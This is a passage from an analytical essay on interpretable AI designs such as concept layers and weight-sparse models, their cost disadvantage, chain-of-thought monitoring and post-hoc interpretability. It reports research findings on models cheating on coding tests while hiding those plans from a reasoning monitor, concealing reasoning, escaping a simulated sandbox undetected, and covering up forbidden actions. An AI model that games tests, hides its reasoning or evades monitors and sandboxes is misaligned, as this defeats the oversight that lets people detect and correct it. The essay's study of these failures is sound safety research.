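In the "bicycle" example above, the named concepts contribute 1.9, the unnamed one 0.9 and the residual 0.7. The share is 2.8 / 3.5, or 80%, but the named concepts supply only 54% of the total. Because the formula counts named and unnamed concepts together, the named ones could account for much or little of a share of 87.6%.

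One of Guide Labs' own experiments shows how much the unnamed concepts can affect the figure. In a smaller model, Guide Labs gave these concepts a full table of embeddings instead of a compressed one. The figure rose from about 80% to 90%, making the model more interpretable by this measure, but the match between the named concepts and their names stayed the same.

The vertical bars in the formula remove minus signs, so contributions that cancel each other out in the score still count toward the concepts' share. If the known concepts add 4 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 0.5, the concepts' share is 94%, even though the net score equals the residual's contribution.

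People may still be able to understand unnamed concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50 that the model learned on its own. But someone has to interpret these after training, and a concept layer was supposed to make that unnecessary.

The split is also exact only because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. The three parts would add up to the original hidden state even if every concept had a random embedding. When nobody edits the concepts, an engineer could remove the module from the finished model, send the hidden state straight to the output, and get the same scores.

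*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design without this bypass, in which a module built the output from known and unknown concepts only. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in a small model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 31% without the residual, against 36% with it, so the company kept the residual.

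The finished Steerling-8B seems to depend less on its residual. Guide Labs reports that removing it had only a small effect on several tests. This is good evidence that the named and unnamed concepts together contain most of the information required for those tests. Removing the unnamed concepts as well would show how the model performs with the named ones alone.

### Do the named concepts cause the output?

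A pseudonymous forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable "without the attributed concepts actually having causal effect on the model's decisions". The post reports no experiment.

The objection fails for the last step of the calculation, because a concept's contribution is part of the sum that produces the score, and deleting it changes the score by a known amount. An ordinary probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept inside a finished model. Detecting a concept this way doesn't guarantee that it affects the score, because a model can contain information that it never uses.

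It applies more strongly to everything before that step. Suppose a user asks for the dose of a medicine. The concept layer might show strong contributions from "medicine" and "dosage", but these would raise the scores of 50 mg and 500 mg alike. The backbone has to determine which number is right, and the concept layer doesn't show how it does so. The backbone might also select an answer first, in which case the concepts would only describe that answer's topic. Guide Labs accepts part of this point and writes that it does not claim the whole model is understandable.

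A named unit can also leak, meaning that it carries information its name doesn't cover. In Guide Labs' example, a unit named "sports" also carries information about gender. The sum would still include the unit's effect correctly, but the name would describe only part of what the unit carries. To discourage leakage, the company replaced the model's own activations with the correct labels about half the time during most of the main training run. It phased this out in the final round, because no correct labels are available when people use the model. From then on, training could again reward activations that carried extra information.

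The company's measurements might not reveal such leakage. One checks whether the model detects the labelled concepts, and another checks whether the known and unknown parts are correlated. For the third, Mistral, the model that named the concepts, rated how well the tokens each concept promotes fit its name, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. A "sports" unit that promoted sporting words but also carried information about gender could do well on all three.

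Steering provides a more practical test, since a model that uses a concept should respond when someone strengthens it. After the main training run, Steerling-8B often didn't respond. Guide Labs added concept embeddings to the hidden states inside the backbone and had Mistral rate the resulting text. Steering produced more of the intended concept than asking for it in the prompt, but the writing was much worse, and the combined score was lower (1.02 out of 2, against 1.16 for prompting). Some less common concepts never became active at any steering strength. The company then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised the combined score to 1.15, about the same as the earlier score for prompting.

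This kind of steering tests more than the exact sum, because the added embedding has to pass through several layers of the backbone. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that the effect of adding to a hidden state can be unpredictable in ordinary language models. A single list of numbers steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly Hewitt applied it. Adding together two lists that each worked for one task could steer the model towards an unrelated task. Hewitt did not test Steerling-8B, and the result doesn't affect the sum at the output, where doubling an activation always doubles its contribution. But it suggests that a concept's name may be a poor guide to what its embedding will do earlier in the network.

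Guide Labs has also become more careful in its claims about tracing output to training data. Its February announcement referred to the data that "drove" the output. The June report explains that the model retrieves passages similar to its output, and that this similarity does not show the passages influenced the output.

Outside researchers have tried using the concept contributions to explain a change in behaviour. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), they put examples in the prompt that encouraged Steerling-8B to recommend actions, then asked it questions such as what to do about a headache and tiredness. The answers became more overconfident. The concepts whose contributions changed most were mainly about procedures and general reasoning, with medical concepts playing a smaller part. This suggests that the model had changed its style of answering more than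 its view of the illness, but it doesn't explain why the backbone responded to the examples in that way.

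## Would competition defeat transparent designs again?

Weight-sparse models probably wouldn't replace ordinary language models, because they need far more computation to reach the same ability. Concept layers have a better chance of competing. They avoid most of the problems that made part models lose, but they do so partly by leaving most of the network as hard to interpret as before.

### Old weaknesses in new designs

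Part models and grammars had four main problems. They were less accurate than convolutional networks, they gained little from extra data, grammars needed detailed labels, and parsing suited the available chips badly. The newer designs share some of these problems:

| Problem | Part models and grammars | Weight-sparse models | Concept layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse results for the same cost | Yes: the DPM scored 20 points below R-CNN on VOC 2007 | Yes: 100 to 1,000 times the computation for similar ability | Slightly in small models, unmeasured in large ones |
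| Little gain from more data | Yes: HOG detectors soon levelled off | Unclear: researchers have kept only small models readable | No sign of it in small models |
| Costly labels | Yes for grammars, less so for the DPM | No: they train on ordinary text or code | Partly: machines write the labels cheaply but loosely |
| Poor fit to hardware | Yes for grammars, no for the DPM | Yes: chips waste most of their work on zeros | No: most of the model is an ordinary transformer |

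Concept layers do well here for much the same reason that DPMs improved once researchers gave them learned features. In both, an ordinary network does most of the processing, and the readable part uses its output.

The second row matters most in the long run. A design that always needs 100 times the computation stays behind by that factor, but one that stops improving, as HOG detectors did, falls further behind every year.

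A small penalty can also grow. Guide Labs reports that its concept module adds a fixed amount to the prediction error, which sounds harmless. But each further reduction in error takes more computation than the last, so making up a fixed amount becomes more expensive as models improve. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove falls by 10% whenever computation doubles, and that the concept module adds 0.02. To match an ordinary model whose removable error is R, the model with concepts needs n extra doublings, where:

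0.9ⁿ = (R − 0.02) / R

| Removable error of the ordinary model | Computation needed to match it |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.3 times as much |
| 0.10 | 4.3 times as much |
| 0.04 | 96 times as much |

These numbers are invented. Guide Labs' small models don't show this happening, but the comparison covers too narrow a range of computation to rule it out.

### From extra cost to delay

AI gets cheaper so quickly that a large extra cost may amount to a fairly short wait. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. If a readable model costs k times as much as an ordinary one of the same ability, the time until it costs what the ordinary one costs today is:

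delay in years = ln k / ln 13

Other estimates of the price fall differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found a 3.23-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark and a 24.5-fold fall on another. The delay depends heavily on which figure is right:

| Extra cost | Price falls 3.23-fold a year | Price falls 13-fold a year | Price falls 24.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
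| 2 times | 7 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 11 months | 9 months |
| 100 times | 3.9 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.9 years | 2.7 years | 2.2 years |

The price of a particular level of performance also falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye found that the price fell 75-fold per year at first and 4.7-fold per year two years later. If the rate slows steadily over those two years and then stays at 4.7-fold, a 100-fold cost disappears in about 1.4 years and a 1,000-fold cost in about 2.7 years.

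Waiting doesn't close the cost gap between readable and ordinary models, because ordinary models get cheaper too. In early 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents. A readable model that cost 100 times as much as Luna would answer a question for 4 cents. That would have been a bargain in early 2025, but a buyer in 2026 would compare it with Luna's price. Readable models will stay equally far behind as long as the cost ratio stays the same.

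The calculation makes several generous assumptions:

- **The method works at any size.** Nobody has shown this for weight-sparse models.
- **Training costs fall as fast as prices.** Roodman and Bye measured what it costs to run a model, but a readable model also has to be trained.
- **Prices reflect the underlying technology.** Companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up, or sell at a loss to win customers.
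- **Readable models benefit equally from every improvement.** Chips that multiply large blocks of numbers faster do little for a model whose weights are nearly all zero.

If the last assumption fails, the lag grows. Suppose ordinary models become 13 times cheaper each year and readable ones only six times cheaper. The cost ratio then more than doubles every year, so a 100-fold disadvantage becomes 1,000-fold in about three years.

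A lag of one or two years matters more for some jobs than for others. A company that sorts invoices may not need the newest model. A laboratory competing to have the most capable model can't accept that lag, and the most capable models are probably the ones that most need inspection.

### Are readable alternatives realistic?

Some AI safety researchers think the search for a readable alternative to large neural networks is a distraction, because no such alternative exists. They point out that every known system with anything like general intelligence, whether animal or machine, consists of vast numbers of simple connected units. People spent decades on other designs for translation, speech and vision, and networks overtook those designs within a few years. These researchers also argue that a model that predicts all kinds of human writing has to represent nearly everything people write about,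 so any equally good model should be hard to read, whatever its components.

The history of vision supports the first argument. The second is only partly right. A model of a complicated subject does need some minimum complexity, but two models of the same subject can differ a lot in readability. Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1 had far more readable neurons than the original, and researchers could explain more of the weights in Drori's sparse language model than in the dense one. Each comparison used the same training data, so design and training must account for some of the difficulty of reading a model.

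A successful explanation of a trained network may not show how to build a readable system directly, because such a system can exist and still be hard to find. A standard network that sets negative values to zero can be rewritten as a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, that always gives the same answer as the network. But the tree may be enormous, and a program that learns decision trees from examples might never have found it. Training a network first may be the only practical way to get some readable systems.

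Another objection is that designers who impose a structure are guessing how the world divides up. If they guess wrong, the model performs badly or works around the structure, and they can't tell from the failure what the right structure would have been. A small decision tree, for example, is easy to read, but the systems that performed well combined hundreds of trees, and nobody could read those at a glance.

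Supporters of sparse models reply that a guess can be useful without being exactly right. Sparse autoencoders roughly assume that only a few concepts matter at any moment. Gao and colleagues added the assumption that each component interacts with only a few others, and their circuits became much smaller. These two crude guesses produced real progress, although Drori's tests show that a small circuit can still misrepresent the model. Starting from rough guesses would have helped less with part models, because researchers had no good way to tell whether a DPM had the wrong parts or just poor features.

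If designers guess the right structure, it should make the model more capable as well as easier to interpret, because training no longer has to search through worse structures. The interpretable design would then outperform opaque ones, and developers would adopt it without persuasion. The drawback for safety is that this could speed up progress before anyone understood the models well enough to control them.

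Convolution is the best example of a structural guess that succeeded. It helped networks learn to see with fewer weights, and nearly everyone in the field adopted it. But a structure can match the world well enough to win without making the rest of the network interpretable. The original InceptionV1 was built from convolutions, and researchers still couldn't interpret many of its neurons.

### Other reasons to build readable models

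A readable model can be worth building even if it isn't competitive. Gao thinks even a model far behind the frontier would be valuable for research, and OpenAI's bracket circuit gives this view some support, because researchers used it to predict a mistake that dense models also made. It's uncertain how far such findings apply to dense models, since Sheng and Fu found little overlap between the circuits of dense and sparse models. Small models may also lack the abilities that worry people most, such as planning a deception, in which case researchers couldn't use them to learn how a more capable model would do it.

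Another argument is that if researchers could take networks apart and understand every piece, they could build new systems from those pieces, which should be safer than repairing a system that grew without a plan. Similarly, an engineer who knows how each part of a car works can build one from the right parts instead of altering some other machine until it behaves like a car.

The weakness of this argument is that building a model takes much more knowledge than checking one. An inspector might detect that a model is deceiving its user by reading a small part of its activity, without knowing how the model does arithmetic or translates French. Someone building the model from scratch would need to know all of that. Interpretability research could therefore become very useful long before it let anyone design a competitive model.

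The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the most optimistic case for readable models, though for a narrower set of problems. In 2019 she argued that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions, because readable ones are often just as accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues found that three rules predicted new arrests about as accurately:

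1. Predict an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict one if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
3. Otherwise, predict one if the person has more than three previous offences.

The rules predict that no one else will be arrested. A reader can check them in seconds and object, for example, that they treat young men more harshly than young women.

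The rules work because somebody has already turned each person's history into a few meaningful quantities, such as age and number of offences. A photograph contains only pixels, and part models were weakest at turning pixels into something useful. Rudin also helped to develop ProtoPNet, which uses learned features, but its similarity ratings for image patches often differed from people's. So her argument is convincing for tables of well-chosen facts, but much less so for images or open-ended text.

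### Readable reasoning that nobody designed

Leading language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers trained them to do this because it improves the answers, but it also provides one kind of transparency. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to work out each token, and writing lets it store a partial result and continue from there. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408.

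People can read these steps, and so can a second AI model that monitors for problems. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well an observer can use the system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. If a coding agent writes that it will alter the tests because it can't fix the program, a monitor can stop it before it does so.

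*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, UK AISI and other organisations, calls monitoring models' written reasoning a "unique opportunity" for safety. It acknowledges that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed, recommends using this monitoring alongside other methods, and warns that the opportunity might be fragile. Written reasoning is readable only because models learned to reason in human language, and competition gives developers no particular reason to keep it readable.

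Three developments could make it less useful. One is training that rewards or punishes what a model writes. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment that penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to leave those plans out of its reasoning but often went on cheating, which a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed.

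It isn't clear that developers should always avoid such training. In process supervision, they reward a model for sound reasoning steps as well as for a correct final answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies, says future research may favour process supervision even if it makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. It also warns that technical and commercial pressures could end this way of monitoring models.

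More capable models also have less need to write out their reasoning. Researchers at UK AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but they suggest that a model can now do a good deal of work without leaving a written record.

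Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The third development would be for models to stop reasoning in text. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information to the next step. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. A model that fed its hidden state back into itself could therefore pass on much more than one that had to pick a word. Researchers at Meta built such a system, called Coconut, in 2024. It did better than written reasoning on a test of logical planning, using fewer steps, but worse on school mathematics problems. If this approach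 becomes clearly better in general, developers will have to choose between a more capable model and one whose reasoning they can read.

UK AISI's other tests show that the problem is serious but limited. Researchers told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models would hide something without being told to.

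In another test, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

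Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This weakening came within about two years of reasoning models becoming common. Written reasoning made models better, so developers never had to give up performance for interpretability. That also makes it vulnerable, because a developer who finds a better way for models to reason has a commercial motive to use that instead.

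### Explaining models afterwards

Post-hoc interpretability has a competitive advantage because researchers can apply it to the best model available, so the developer doesn't need to accept a weaker model or wait two years. The method also only needs to work well enough to answer the question at hand.

The largest research teams have moved further in this practical direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed for a full account of how models work but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

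One of Lindsey's reasons is that models have already misbehaved outside the laboratory, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators need to explain the behavior of the model that caused it. Studying a readable model of similar ability would not help them much, because that model might have acted for different reasons or might not have misbehaved at all.

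Natural language autoencoders are a good example of the newer tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first learns to turn a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers:

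internal activity → description → rebuilt activity

Training rewards the two copies when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. If the first copy leaves out something important, the second can't restore it, so the descriptions should become more informative as training continues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this happened in three Claude models. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool helped to reveal cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its written reasoning didn't include this.

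The method rewards a description only for being useful to the second copy, not for being true or easy to understand. Because the two copies could in principle settle on misleading phrases that work as a private code, the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. Misleading explanations are the usual weakness of post-hoc tools, some of which produce plausible explanations even for networks that have learned nothing. Lindsey still considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and use monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, because the model's written reasoning may reveal less and less.

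In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He bet strongly that post-hoc interpretability tools would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but worried that AI might advance too quickly for them to arrive in time. The team's change of priorities makes the 2027 goal look optimistic, though a narrower tool can detect a problem without explaining the whole network.

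There is also a middle course, in which developers use interpretability tools to guide training without fixing the model's structure in advance. The company Goodfire calls this intentional design. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text that works through some arithmetic in the speech of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic, but it also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to split each training update into labelled features. The strength of a feature in the update is roughly:

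strength = feature's activation × (feature's direction · gradient)

The gradient is the list of changes that would reduce the error. A developer can see that the update would strengthen both arithmetic and pirate speech, and try to keep only the arithmetic. Deleting the pirate direction from the update doesn't work, because the model still learns the habit another way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem.

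Goodfire believes its approach is consistent with the Bitter Lesson, since people choose which lessons the model keeps and leave the structure to training. That seems right, and it should make the approach easier to combine with the best models than weight sparsity is. But the approach still depends on accurate labels, and Goodfire has a financial interest in the claim because it sells interpretability technology.

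A model may also learn to fool any tool that developers use in its training, as OpenAI's model learned to omit its plans to cheat from its reasoning. Goodfire reports some success in avoiding this. To reduce false statements, it trained a small detector, or probe, and ran it on a frozen copy of the model, which training couldn't alter. The probe could still detect false statements in the trained model. Goodfire also suggests using one set of tools in training and keeping another for testing. No one knows whether the second set would stay reliable in a frontier model.

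### Do laws and buyers reward transparency?

The VOC contest gave part models no credit for being readable. Current AI developers face a somewhat different market, since some customers need explanations and some laws require them. Amodei gives the example of mortgage lenders, who can't use opaque models because they must legally be able to explain their decisions. He also expects interpretability to give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations.

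These rules usually require reasons for a particular decision, which is much less demanding than requiring a readable network. American lenders, for example, have to give applicants the main reasons for a refusal. A simple scorecard makes this easy. If an applicant loses 30 points for a low income and 45 for two missed payments, the lender can report both. Rudin's argument works well for this kind of problem because the information already comes as a short list of meaningful facts.

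A concept layer might not help the lender much. It could show that "credit risk" raised the score of the word "refused", but not why the backbone classified the loan as risky. The lender would need either a post-hoc explanation of the backbone or a simpler model.

Law could still change the competition. If regulators allowed only readable models in some field, those models would compete only with one another, and being two years behind the frontier would matter much less. Amodei thinks it is too early to require companies to inspect their models' internal workings, because nobody knows exactly what such a law should require. He would rather require them to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. That rule would put some pressure on companies to do interpretability work, but it would favour post-hoc methods, which companies can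 use on the models they already have.

Amodei's company sells AI models, and his prediction that customers will pay for explanations is not evidence that they do. Guide Labs is making a similar bet with Steerling-8B. The price trend makes the market difficult for both companies, because a customer who wants an explanation can usually get a more capable opaque model for the same money and ask it to explain its answers. Those explanations may be wrong, but many customers have no way to tell.

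A more direct approach would be to measure readability and attach consequences to the score. The Frontier Model Forum recommends developing standards for the monitorability of written reasoning and using them in decisions about developing and releasing models. But VOC's side contest for locating body parts never became popular, and a monitorability score could also attract little interest unless a poor result can delay a model's release.
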